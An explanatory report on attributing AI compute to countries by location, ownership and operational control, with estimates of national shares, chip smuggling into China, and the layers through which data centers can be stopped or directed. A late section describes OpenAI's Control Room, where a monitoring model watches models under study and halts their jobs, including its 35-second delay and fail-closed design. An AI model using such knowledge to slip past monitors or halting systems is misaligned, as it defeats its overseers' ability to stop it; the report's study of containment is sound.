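# Attributing AI Compute to Countries: Location, Ownership and Operational Control

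## What does it mean to say that AI compute belongs to a country?

AI compute is the computing capacity of the specialised chips that train and run AI models. For large models, almost all of it is in data centers, industrial buildings that supply thousands of these chips with electricity, cooling and fast network connections. When politicians and researchers speak of a country's compute, they can mean the chips located in the country, the chips its companies own, or the chips whose work somebody in the country can direct or stop. If an American company builds a data center in Ohio and trains its own models there on its own chips, the chips belong to the United States in all three senses. In other cases, the answer often depends on which sense is used. For example, a local firm may own the land and the building, a foreign firm may own the chips, and the customer may come from a third country.

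An analyst's choice of meaning matters for export controls, court orders and war planning. It also matters for assessing whether a domestic faction, such as a junta or a ruling circle that overrides the constitution, could take over and use the machines in a country.

### What a data center contains

*Compute at Scale*, Pilz and Heim's 2023 survey of the industry, describes the layout of a data center. Chips sit in servers, and servers sit in racks. Each rack has a unit that distributes power and a switch that connects its servers to the others and to the internet. The racks are surrounded by transformers that step down electricity from the grid, batteries that supply power for the first minutes of an outage, diesel generators for longer outages, and a cooling plant that uses 10 to 30% of the electricity. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Cloud Computing*,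 an advanced AI chip can draw up to 1,000 watts, about four times as much as an ordinary data center processor, and all of that power turns into heat, which the cooling plant must remove. The power supply therefore limits how much computing a site can do, which is why the industry measures sites in megawatts.

Servers and networks account for most of the capital cost of an AI data center. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI chips and data centers, estimates in the *Methodology* of its data center database that the capital cost is $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for the building, land and utility works. Few firms can provide everything a data center needs. Site developers hold land, permits and grid connections that can take years to obtain. Cloud companies, which rent out computing over the internet, have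 chips and the software to run them. AI developers have models and customers, but often lack the cash to buy tens of billions of dollars of hardware.

So the industry splits the work, and did so long before the AI boom. Pilz and Heim classify about 60% of data centers of all kinds as "enterprise", where one company owns and runs both the building and the hardware, and 40% as "colocation", where a specialist firm runs the building and other companies install their own machines in it.

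European law makes this distinction in its definitions. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), which governs energy reporting, a colocation operator sells space, security, network access, power and cooling, while the colocation customer owns and manages the servers. A "co-hosting" operator supplies the servers as well. Data centers must report their owner, operator and location as separate items. These definitions can mislead anyone counting compute, because the "operator" of a colocation site may have no access to the servers. From here on, "operator" means the firm that runs the machines day to day and holds the administrative credentials.

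### Who decides what

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces a financing that shows how many parties one project can involve. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, needed chips and places to put them. One of those places is Lake Mariner, a site that the developer TeraWulf is building out.

Project companies sponsored by TeraWulf own the buildings. A building owner decides who may occupy the halls and on what terms, and usually controls the power and cooling. The initial lease at Lake Mariner runs for ten years, with two five-year extension options.

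The chips belong to a different company, AI XPV Platform, which exists only for this transaction. It buys racks of TPUs (Google's own AI chips) and leases them to Anthropic for five years. A chip owner can decide who leases the chips next, whether to sell them, and, when the contract allows, whether to repossess them. Because AI XPV Platform is a shell company structured around a debt, the people behind it matter more than which company legally owns the chips.

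Those people are mostly lenders. Investors committed $34.5 billion for the racks and $3.2 billion for the Lake Mariner buildings, secured by the racks and buildings. Lending doesn't let them choose what the chips compute. Their claim on the collateral matters in a default. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, the chip company that backs most of the debt, can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. If the tenant of the buildings stops paying, Google can cover the rent and take over that lease. A joint-venture partner, unlike a lender, owns part of the asset from the start, and the venture's agreement determines how much say it has.

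The tenant, Fluidstack, rents the completed halls, supplies the capacity to Anthropic, and sells Anthropic deployment and operating services. An operator works through a control plane, the software that starts, stops, assigns and monitors machines, and its staff can do this from another country. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) says firms in this position can help a regulator by securing the systems, keeping records of who uses them, verifying what customers are doing, and restricting or cutting off access. The ability to restrict or cut off access matters most here, because a firm that can cut off a customer on a regulator's behalf can also do it for other reasons or on someone else's orders.

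Anthropic is the user. A user may own nothing on the site but still has considerable control, because it chooses the programs, within the limits of its contract, and keeps the results. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) reports that cloud partners own virtually all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use. The developers may not direct all of it. When a cloud company sells access to a developer's models on its own service, the developer may be unable to move those chips to research.

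The last party is the chip vendor, which decides whom to supply and keeps some influence after the sale through software and support. S&P Global notes that a vendor can suspend or revoke commercial software licences, either by choice or because a government compels it. A running cluster may still be able to compute without a licence, so losing one would not necessarily disrupt it immediately.

In this project, Google is both the source of the chips and the guarantor of the rent, and nothing in the structure requires the parties to be from the same country. Public labels simplify these arrangements. The developer Crusoe (2025) announced that its flagship campus in Abilene, Texas, was running on Oracle's cloud for Stargate, OpenAI's infrastructure programme. In its list of the largest data centers, Epoch AI calls the same campus "OpenAI Stargate Abilene" and names Oracle as the owner.

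### Three ways of assigning compute to a country

Attribution by location credits compute to the country where the data center stands. A major advantage of this method is that people can check it. Epoch AI's analysts find sites in satellite images by their cooling units, backup generators and substations, whereas the chip owner may be unclear and rental deals are often secret. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, who made a first attempt in 2024 to map where public cloud AI chips are, give another reason to use location. They argue that states hosting compute are likely to be better placed to impose their rules on AI systems. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, accept that a host has a legal claim but deny that the claim amounts to control. They note that several governments may make legal claims over the same facility, and that whether any of them succeeds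 depends on its enforcement power, international agreements and the company's cooperation.

Attribution by ownership credits compute to the owner's home country, meaning the country of its headquarters or ultimate parent. But "owner" could mean the owner of the building, the owner of the chips or the investors behind a shell company. Going by strict legal title, an analyst would credit the Lake Mariner racks to the home country of AI XPV Platform, which is not very useful. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a public dataset of who holds the world's AI chips, avoids strict legal criteria. It credits some jointly owned compute to the technology company involved, and credits rented compute to the cloud company rather than to the customer. These conventions are reasonable, but different ones would credit some chips to other companies and sometimes to other countries.

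Attribution by operational control credits compute to the country whose people or firms can decide what the data center computes or stop it computing. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) similarly equates sovereignty over AI infrastructure with the ability to observe the system and to make, validate and act on decisions. Operational control comes closest to what most people want to know, but it is also the hardest to observe. Like ownership, it can be split among several parties. The operator holds the credentials, the user chooses the programs, the building owner has access to the circuit breakers, and the vendor controls the licences.

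*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) uses a different scheme. It classifies compute at three levels, by territory, by the nationality of the data center's owner and by the nationality of the chip vendor, and finds that which countries have "compute sovereignty" depends on the level. The vendor level is useful for studying supply chains but less useful for distinguishing between data centers, since any data center full of Nvidia chips counts as American wherever it is located. The scheme also has no separate category for the operator, which is a real limitation when the owner and the operator are different firms.

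### One facility, three answers

Suppose a state-linked property firm owns a building in its own country, with enough power for 100 megawatts of computing equipment. A foreign cloud company fills the building with its own chips and runs them from its headquarters abroad. An AI developer from a third country rents all the capacity for five years.

Based on Epoch AI's cost figures, the cloud company has invested about $2.6 billion in the building and the local side about $1.2 billion. Capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. If the hall had as many H100e per megawatt as Abilene, where Epoch AI counts 1.019 million H100e on 824 megawatts, it would hold about 124,000 H100e.

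| What the analyst goes by | Country credited with the 124,000 H100e |
|---|---|
| Location | Host country |
| Ownership of the building | Host country |
| Ownership of the chips | Cloud company's home country |
| Control, going by who holds the credentials | Cloud company's home country |
| Control, going by who chooses the programs | Developer's home country |

The host country, the cloud company's country and the developer's country each have a fair claim to the compute. The host country's police can enter the site, and its grid supplies the power. The cloud company paid for about two thirds of the facility and can cut off any customer. The developer uses the chips to produce its models, and nobody else can rent them for five years. A comparison of how much compute each country's AI industry can use should credit these chips to the developer's country, even though the developer owns nothing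 at the site.

Each answer can also change without the others. If the cloud company sold its chips to the property firm but continued to operate them, the host country would gain 124,000 H100e by ownership, while the chips' location and operator would stay the same. Executives of the Emirati AI company G42 have explored a sale in the opposite direction, offering a majority stake to American companies to keep their access to chips, according to The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. That sale would change the owner's home country but not the data centers' location. NYU DRI's *The AI Race Beyond Chips* makes the general point that ownership is not the same as control, and that contracts determine both.

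### Stopping the machines and using them

Operational control, as defined above, can mean either of two abilities. The power to deny is the ability to stop a data center from working for others, and the power to use is the ability to make it do useful work for oneself.

Many parties can deny others the use of compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists excludability among the basic properties of compute, meaning that the owner of a physical chip can prevent others from using it, which is much harder to do with data or algorithms. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) observes that disabling the cooling, transformers or generators can also take a large cluster offline. In the hypothetical facility, the property firm can open a breaker, the cloud company can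 lock the developer's account, and the host government can send soldiers to cut the power.

Far fewer parties can use compute than can interrupt it, because using it requires electricity, cooling, a network, working hardware, credentials, software, people who know the system and a program worth running, all at once. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* argues that compute, unlike oil, has no single geographic point of capture, only several chokepoints, including chips, software, energy and data centers. A party that controls one chokepoint can therefore interrupt the work, but it needs all of them open to get the work done. The property firm, for example, can cut the power, but this does not let it use the computers, which belong to someone else.

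A host country that can credibly threaten to shut down a multibillion-dollar facility may be able to pressure the operator into running workloads for it, and so use the compute without having direct access to the machines. Whether the threat works depends on what the operator stands to lose and on who else is giving it orders.

### What the choice is for

No attribution is correct for every purpose. For trade policy, a count by location can miss the users whose access matters. The Congressional Research Service describes a widely reported loophole in US export controls, in which data centers in third countries bought large numbers of advanced chips and developers in restricted countries then used them remotely through local cloud companies. The chips never entered a restricted country, so officials could find the problem only by looking at who used them.

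Each facility needs at least two country entries for legal authority, since the host country can claim authority over what happens on its territory and the home country can claim it over its companies abroad.

Location still matters in war because it affects which data centers an enemy can reach. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Middle East. Brookings reports that Iranian state media said the Bahrain site was attacked because it supported American military and intelligence operations. Even if Iran chose the site because of its users, as that account suggests, a change of ownership would not have moved it out of range.

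A domestic faction poses a different threat from a foreign air force because it wants the machines intact. If it takes the capital, it may gain control of the police and the grid and secure the building owner's cooperation within days, which would give it most of the power to deny others use of the machines. Its ability to use the chips itself depends on the operator, particularly on whether the credentials and the people who know how to use them are inside the country or beyond the faction's reach. Registers of buildings and chip owners do not record where those credentials and people are.

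## How much does a country's share change when the attribution rule changes?

The United States has a little over 70% of the world's AI compute by either location or ownership. China's share ranges from about 5%, counting only the chips that Chinese companies have bought legally, to about 12%, counting all the chips that Chinese developers can access. Shares change most in other countries, where American companies run many of the data centers. No dataset gives the location, owner and operator of the same chips worldwide, so comparing the rules requires several datasets that count different things.

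### The American share

Epoch AI uses customs records and data on domestic production to estimate where chips are located. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. These figures are the main result of Epoch AI's Chip Imports explorer, released in October 2026.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates ownership by taking the number of AI chips the main vendors are estimated to have sold and dividing them among buyers, using company accounts, analysts' estimates and evidence about large data centers. Google owns the most, with about 5 million H100e, roughly a quarter of the world's total, and almost 4 million of that is its own TPUs. A later Epoch AI analysis put the combined share of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at 71% at the end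 of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

Five American companies own that 71%, so it is a minimum for the United States. Other American owners include the cloud company CoreWeave and the AI developer xAI, now part of SpaceX. At the end of 2025, xAI was using about 615,000 H100e, or about 3% of the world's total, and owned most of it. Epoch AI also assigns a significant minority of chips to "other" owners. The American share by ownership is probably 74% or more.

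The location and ownership figures nearly match, but they may cover different chips. If an American company owned 100,000 chips in Malaysia and a foreign company owned 100,000 chips in Texas, switching from location to ownership would reassign all 200,000 and leave the American total unchanged. American hyperscalers often build abroad, but Epoch AI's ownership data does not record where the chips are, so these totals cannot show how many chips would be reassigned.

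Use is harder to estimate, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) attempts it for only five developers. These are its estimates for December 2025:

| Developer | Compute used, median (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
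| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because Epoch AI does not know how the parent companies divide their chips between these labs, other products and, in Google's case, cloud customers. The evidence for OpenAI is better because the company has disclosed its power capacity, which grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later.

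OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they run. Together they used about 2.9 million H100e, nearly half the total for the five developers. Counting by ownership attributes almost all of this compute to Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Amazon and Google. Because the owners and users are all American, the choice of rule affects which companies the compute is attributed to, but not which country.

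Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so attributing compute by the developer's own headquarters would credit the United Kingdom with 1.6 million H100e, about 8% of the world's total. Attributing it by the ultimate parent's headquarters would credit all of it to the United States. The second rule makes more sense here, since Google owns most of the chips and decides how many DeepMind gets, but anyone publishing a dataset has to state which rule it follows.

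The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e, or roughly 30% of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI has no comparable estimates for Chinese developers or for the thousands of smaller users, so its data cannot yet show each country's share of compute by use.

### China's share

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the top American hyperscalers. The estimate covers chips that the analysts infer were sold to companies based in mainland China. It leaves out smuggled chips and compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

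Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. This figure is a weighted blend of a supply-side estimate and a demand-side estimate. For the supply side, the analysts collected allegations from indictments and press investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100e. They reduced this for claims that may be false and shipments that may never have arrived, then scaled it up for undetected smuggling, and got a median of about 530,000. For the demand side, they multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the chips each might sell in a year, added an allowance for buyers who bypass the market, and got about 700,000. The blended figure is closer to the higher estimate, even though the analysts gave the lower one more weight, because averaging two skewed distributions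 pushes the median up.

Much depends on a guess about what fraction of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI uses a median of 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and a range of 10 to 80%. About nine tenths of the alleged total comes from two cases, one against employees of the server maker Supermicro and one involving the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. Most of the allegations have yet to be proved in court.

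Two earlier estimates are lower than Epoch AI's, but the ranges overlap. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated about 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024 alone, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100e for 2024 and 2025 together. The three estimates support each other less than independent ones would, because ChinaTalk's calculation starts from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI took most of its assumptions about the sellers from CNAS.

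Including the median estimate of smuggled chips raises China's ownership share from just over 5% to between 8 and 9%. The 90% range for smuggling alone gives a share of roughly 7% to 13%. The world total should stay the same, because Nvidia sold most of these chips and they are probably already in Epoch AI's sales figures under a front company or a foreign cloud. A larger Chinese share therefore means a smaller share for other buyers.

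Counting rented compute raises China's share further. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up domestic chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign compute that Chinese users reach through the cloud, and concludes that China has access to about an eighth of the world's compute. Most of this comes from domestic companies' compute and remote access. Access is a weaker form of control than ownership, because a foreign cloud company can end a rental but can't easily take back a chip in Shenzhen. Access is still the better measure of what Chinese developers can train today.

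### Cloud regions by territory and by company

By location, the rest of the world has little AI compute. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) finds that the United Kingdom, Germany and Japan, all traditional supercomputing powers, now play marginal roles.

Cloud companies tell customers which chips they can rent in which city, and researchers at Oxford have used this information to count the same infrastructure by more than one rule. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins took a first census in October 2023. From the websites of three American and three Chinese companies, they listed each company's cloud regions, which are clusters of connected data centers near one city. They found 187 regions in 39 countries, and 101 of them offered Nvidia chips suited to AI. Of these 101, 27 were in China, 22 in the United States and 52 in other countries.

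China's lead in that count came from older chips. The United States had eight of the nine regions that offered the H100, then Nvidia's best chip, while most Chinese regions offered the V100, released in 2017. The census also left out Google's TPUs and gave a region with a few chips the same weight as a region with many. None of the ten experts the researchers interviewed could or would provide chip quantities. The census is now out of date. In October 2023, for example, none of the three cloud regions in the United Arab Emirates offered any of the chips the researchers were looking for.

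The first census did not consider the nationality of the cloud companies, but the researchers said later work should. Hawkins and colleagues did so in their 2025 study, using data from the end of 2024 and adding three European companies, Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports the count by territory, which was 132 regions with AI chips in 33 countries. A New York Times article that the NZ Herald reprinted in 2025 gives the count by company.

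| | AI cloud regions on its territory | AI cloud regions run by its companies |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 26 (20%) | 87 (66%) |
| China | 22 (17%) | 39 (30%) |
| European Union (companies: all Europe) | 27 (20%) | 6 (5%) |
| Everywhere else | 57 (43%) | 0 |

The American share of cloud regions more than triples when the rule changes from territory to the company's nationality. American companies ran 63 of their 87 regions outside the United States, and Chinese companies ran 19 of their 39 outside China, so at least 82 of the 132 regions, or 62%, are attributed to a different country under the second rule. Hawkins and colleagues call this rule ownership, but it counts operators at least as much as owners, because a cloud company runs the control plane for its regions whether it owns or leases the buildings.

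The last row shows zero because the nine companies selected for the study all come from the United States, China or Europe. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that smaller local providers may contribute meaningfully in their home markets. The selection also weakens their finding that only the United States, China and a handful of European countries have AI regions on their own territory run by their own companies. The study can show how much the large foreign clouds have built in Brazil or India, but not how much domestic companies have built there.

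Attribution by chip vendor, the third rule in the study, gives the United States an even larger share. According to the New York Times article, 16 of the 19 regions that Chinese companies run abroad use Nvidia chips. A Chinese-run region in Singapore that uses Nvidia chips would count as Singaporean by territory, Chinese by company and American by vendor.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has adopted the Oxford method for its own statistics. The OECD paper *The geography of AI compute* notes the same limitation, that the method shows which types of chip are available in a place but not how many. The OECD now collects the data automatically, covers units smaller than regions, and grades each unit by the best chip available there. It has not yet added Huawei, Oracle or CoreWeave. Oracle and CoreWeave are among OpenAI's main suppliers, so the tracker misses a good deal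 of the compute at the frontier.

### Who operates data centers outside the United States

To find operators directly, Richardson and colleagues used a standard question to ask Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects", such as data centers, supercomputers or partnerships with large companies. They searched by hand where the tool found nothing clear, and reviewed every entry manually. By the third quarter of 2024, they had found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, with $360 billion of recorded investment. They excluded the United States because its data centers are already under American law.

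A company counted as an operator if it ran the data center or provided cloud services there. The researchers began with a list of 26 well-known companies, which they labelled as operators by default, and then checked each case and removed companies that had supplied only money or hardware. Since most projects do not disclose their chips, they used investment value as a proxy for compute. The appendix to Richardson and colleagues breaks down the results:

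| Nationality of the operator | Share of projects | Share of value | Share of AI projects | Share of AI value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Same as the host country (other than China) | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| No operator found | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies operate fewer than one in five projects but account for nearly half of the investment, because they run the largest ones. Richardson and colleagues say that foreign companies operate projects worth about 53% of the total value, which appears to be the sum of the American 48% and the Chinese 5%. But most of that 5% is in China, and only 1% of the total value is in projects that Chinese companies run abroad, so the foreign share is closer to 49%.

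The main weakness is the last row of the table, which holds the unattributed projects. Depending on who runs them, the American share of value could be anything from 48 to 84%, and the share run by host countries' own companies could be anything from 11 to 47%. Richardson and colleagues point out that Americans run about 75% of the value for which they found an operator, but applying that figure to the rest would be risky because the missing operators are probably domestic more often than the known ones. A press report on a new data center is likely to mention Microsoft if Microsoft is involved and less likely to name a local telecoms company, and 22 of the 26 companies on the default list are American or Chinese. The missing domestic operators matter for the threat from a domestic faction because a domestic operator is the most likely to keep its credentials and staff within the faction's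 reach.

The definition of an operator is also loose. The default list includes Equinix, which is mainly a colocation firm and may have no access to the servers in its buildings.

Investment value is a rough proxy for compute. The $360 billion includes planned projects, some of which will never be built, and Richardson and colleagues found reports of delays, cancellations or other serious setbacks for 12% of the projects. How much compute a billion dollars buys also depends on how much of it goes to chips rather than land and buildings, and on which generation of chips was on sale. The data predates the deals President Trump signed in May 2025 to give Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates more American chips.

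The American share grows again if smaller roles count. American companies were operators, owners, funders or hardware suppliers in projects worth 68% of the total value and 93% of the AI value. Every AI project with available information on its GPUs used American designs. The 93% figure is the relevant one for an American official deciding whether export controls can affect a project, but even the 56% figure may overstate American companies' ability to log in to the machines.

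### Why the shares cannot be subtracted

China has about 10% of AI compute by location and just over 5% by ownership. For several reasons, the gap of about 5 points can't be taken as the amount of smuggled or foreign-owned compute in China, even though Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling, 3% of the world's total, would seem to explain most of it.

The import and ownership shares are hard to compare partly because they cover different periods. The import shares cover the years since 2022, as of October 2026, while the ownership shares describe the stock at the end of 2025. This difference matters because compute is growing quickly. OpenAI's more than quadrupled in 2025 alone, and a few quarters of new chips can move a national share by several points. Coverage of the vendors is also uneven, since Epoch AI has sales data for Nvidia from 2022, for Google from 2023 and for the other chip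 designers only from 2024.

Chips also take time to reach a data center. Epoch AI's ownership figures mostly count a chip when the vendor books the revenue, which happens on delivery to the immediate customer. If that customer is a server assembler, the finished server still has to reach its owner, and installing a cluster can take weeks or months more. Customs records log goods when they cross a border. A chip can therefore appear in one dataset before the other, and some chips in both are not yet in use.

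Epoch AI's figure for Chinese ownership excludes smuggled chips, but customs records include some of them, since China recorded far more servers arriving from Malaysia than Malaysia recorded sending. Smuggling may well account for part of the gap between 5% and 10%, but the two totals aren't enough to determine how much.

Joint ventures, such as some of xAI's sites and Meta's planned Hyperion campus, also make ownership harder to attribute. Where Epoch AI credits one to the technology company, the dataset does not show a foreign co-investor's share. China's share is uncertain under any rule because the unit of measurement, the H100e, reflects a chip's rated peak speed, and Epoch AI warns that the ratings of Huawei's chips may not match their performance in practice.

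The denominators also differ. The 72% is a share of the world's AI compute, the 66% is a share of 132 cloud regions of unknown size, and the 48% is a share of investment outside the United States. Richardson and colleagues combine two such figures to estimate how much of the world's compute the American government could claim authority over, either because it is on American territory or because it has an American operator. They take a 54% American share of world capacity from the market researcher Synergy and add 48% of the remaining 46% to get 76%, or 80% if they use the operator share for AI projects instead. But Synergy's figure covers all hyperscale data centers, not just those used for AI, and the method assumes that American companies operate the same share of compute in China as in other foreign countries. Richardson and colleagues warn that their result could be too high because data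 on China are scarce.

According to Epoch AI, the United States has 72% of AI compute by location, China has about 10%, and all other countries have 18%. As a rough estimate, if American companies operate 56% of the compute in those other countries and almost none in China, counting by operator instead of location adds about 10 points to the American share, for a total of 82%. That raises the American share by about a seventh and cuts the other countries' share by more than half, to about 8%.

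## Who can direct a data center's work, and who can stop it?

Several parties can stop a data center within minutes, but usually only the operator, or someone with the operator's help, can give it new work. The operator can lock out a customer from another continent but can't stop soldiers from entering the server halls.

A working data center has several layers, and different parties usually control them:

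| Layer | Who usually holds it | From where | What it allows | How fast it acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site, power and cooling | Building owner; the utility for grid power | On site or nearby | Stopping everything | Seconds to minutes at the breakers, often a day or more through the grid |
| Network links | Telecoms carriers and the cloud company | Host country and abroad | Isolating the site | At once |
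| Firmware | Cloud company, server and chip makers | Mostly abroad | Deciding which software a machine will start | At the next restart or update |
| Control plane and credentials | Operator | Anywhere, often the home country | Starting, stopping and reassigning machines | Seconds to minutes |
| Encryption keys | Operator or user | Anywhere | Making stored data unreadable | Seconds to minutes |
| Model weights and software | User | Anywhere | Choosing or withdrawing the programs | Seconds to hours |
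| Support, updates and spare parts | Chip vendor and server makers | Mostly abroad | Letting the site run down | Weeks to years |

The times are rough, and a particular contract or design can change them.

### The building, its power and its cooling

The building owner's staff can stop the machines by opening the breakers that feed the server halls. Many data centers also have an emergency button that cuts the power to a room within seconds. A government that controls only the grid has to wait longer, because data centers commonly store enough diesel for a day or more of backup power. Some AI training sites would stop sooner. They have fewer generators because a developer can resume an interrupted training run from its last saved state.

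Stopping the cooling halts a data center's work almost as quickly as cutting the power. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* puts the practical limit of air cooling at roughly 20 to 30 kilowatts per rack. Nvidia's GB200 racks draw about 120 kilowatts, so they need continuous liquid cooling. If the pumps stop, the chips overheat within minutes and shut down to avoid damage.

An operator abroad lacks comparable physical control of the hardware. Its staff may see remotely that a pump has stopped, but someone at the site has to repair it. The operator may also be unable to move the work elsewhere. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* rates training as the least portable AI workload, because thousands of chips must exchange results constantly. It rates inference, running a finished model for users, as somewhat easier to move. An operator that lost a site could send its chatbot traffic to other data centers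 with spare chips, but a large training run would need another cluster of similar size.

### Network links and the control plane

Telecoms carriers own much of the fibre that connects a data center to the world, and the largest cloud companies also own or lease long-distance lines. A host government can order the local carriers to disconnect a site, which immediately cuts off customers and the operator's staff abroad. Programs already running may continue, or they may stop because they need permission from a system elsewhere, depending on how the operator built its software.

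While a data center's network connection works, the operator's administrators can suspend a customer's account from any office and rent the same machines to someone else. Microsoft suspended the Indian refiner Nayara Energy's account in 2025. S&P Global says that whoever controls the control plane controls the infrastructure, which is right about day-to-day work, but someone with access to the site's breakers can still stop the machines by cutting the power.

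Engineers distinguish the control plane, which directs the work, from the data plane, the machines and software that do the work for customers. In principle the data plane can keep running when the control plane fails, but on December 11, 2024, a control plane failure at OpenAI disrupted the data plane too. OpenAI runs hundreds of clusters with Kubernetes, open-source software that assigns programs to machines. Its engineers had rolled out a new monitoring tool that overloaded the control planes of the larger clusters. Programs on the data plane relied on those control planes to look up each other's network addresses, so they could no longer find each other once the stored addresses expired. The engineers could not simply remove the tool, because they needed the overloaded control planes to do so. All of OpenAI's services were degraded or down during a period of more than four hours.

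A smaller failure followed on July 9, 2025. OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* traces it to a faulty code change on one control-plane cluster, which mostly managed low-priority work but also ran some live models. The fault disrupted one model for about 20 minutes and ChatGPT's search function for about 35. In both cases OpenAI had the credentials, the documentation and the people who had built the system. A group that took over a cluster without those resources would probably need far longer to fix such a fault.

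### Stopping a model from a distance

A user can stop its own programs even when someone else owns the chips. OpenAI, which rents nearly all of its compute, has built a central system for halting its models. According to the safety measures in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026), this system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reports that OpenAI trains its models without internet access and that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

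OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the halting system, which connects every research job that draws output from a model, including training, evaluation and data processing. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), a monitoring model checks the reasoning and actions of the model under study. When it finds a serious problem, the monitoring software sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and blocks the request if not. Temporarily stored permissions can delay the block by up to 35 seconds, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay.

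Control Room also "fails closed". If it breaks down, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software blocks all requests from the jobs it covers until the service returns. If this works as described, an occupier who cut a site off from Control Room would stop OpenAI's research models there.

OpenAI built the system to contain its own models, so the system's usefulness against a takeover is incidental. By November 2026 it covered all research jobs on frontier models, but other research had yet to be added. Released models have separate arrangements for taking them down, and OpenAI has not said how long those take. Stopping the output leaves the chips working, so the cloud company that owns them could give them to another customer a minute later.

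A developer can also centrally withdraw a released model worldwide. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic switched off its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models after the US government issued an export control directive. According to Lee's *AI control*, the directive required Anthropic to block foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, and the company said it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer. Even a country with many chips in its own data centers would have lost access to both models that day.

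### What a cloud region needs from elsewhere

An ordinary cloud region depends on systems in other places, as Amazon's guidance on fault isolation shows. The control plane for users and permissions in Amazon's main worldwide cloud is in Northern Virginia, and each region keeps a working copy of the permissions. If the control plane fails, machines in Frankfurt keep running and existing users can still log in, but administrators can't create users or change anyone's permissions. When a fault hit the Virginia region in October 2025, Amazon warned customers that permission updates might fail in other regions too.

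In June 2025, according to Google, a policy entry with blank fields spread to every region within seconds and crashed the software that authorises requests to its cloud services. For hours, customers around the world could not make changes or use many services, though Google said that machines already running were unaffected. Nobody had ordered a shutdown, but the incident gives an idea of how fast a central change can reach data centers in dozens of countries. It also suggests that cutting off new requests is quicker than stopping work in progress.

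Some cloud products run in the customer's own building but still depend on the provider. According to Microsoft's documentation, Azure Local, which runs on hardware at the customer's site, must connect to Microsoft's cloud at least once every 30 days. If it doesn't, existing virtual machines keep running but the customer can't create new ones. Amazon sells similar racks, called Outposts, and says they aren't designed to work disconnected. A customer that owns or hosts the rack can therefore keep working for a limited time without the provider, though it can continue existing work more easily than it can start new work.

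Providers have had to make large changes to offer versions of their clouds that work on their own. For the disconnected version of Azure Local, Microsoft puts a control plane on the customer's premises. Google sells an "air-gapped" cloud that never needs to connect to Google or the internet, and the customer or a local partner can run it. Amazon opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Germany in January 2026 with its own permissions system, billing, internet address servers and certificate authority, a service that verifies the identity of machines. Amazon allows only people in the European Union to operate it and has arranged for authorised staff there to have a copy of the source code. Amazon says the cloud could keep running indefinitely if cut off from the rest of the world.

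These are the providers' own descriptions, and no large sovereign cloud has yet been tested by months of hostile separation. S&P Global finds that most sovereign services from American hyperscalers still depend on their parent companies' architecture. It recommends either giving trusted local staff authority over the control plane or finding a technical way to verify and limit what it can do.

Relying on local staff also creates a risk, though. A government that buys a disconnected cloud to protect itself from the US government brings the credentials, source code and administrators into its own territory, where a junta that later seized control could reach all of them. In an ordinary foreign-run region, the junta would get only the machines and some local technicians. Protecting against a foreign cut-off in this way therefore weakens protection against a domestic takeover, unless the provider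 keeps some essential permission abroad, in which case the region isn't fully independent.

### Why holding the machines is not enough

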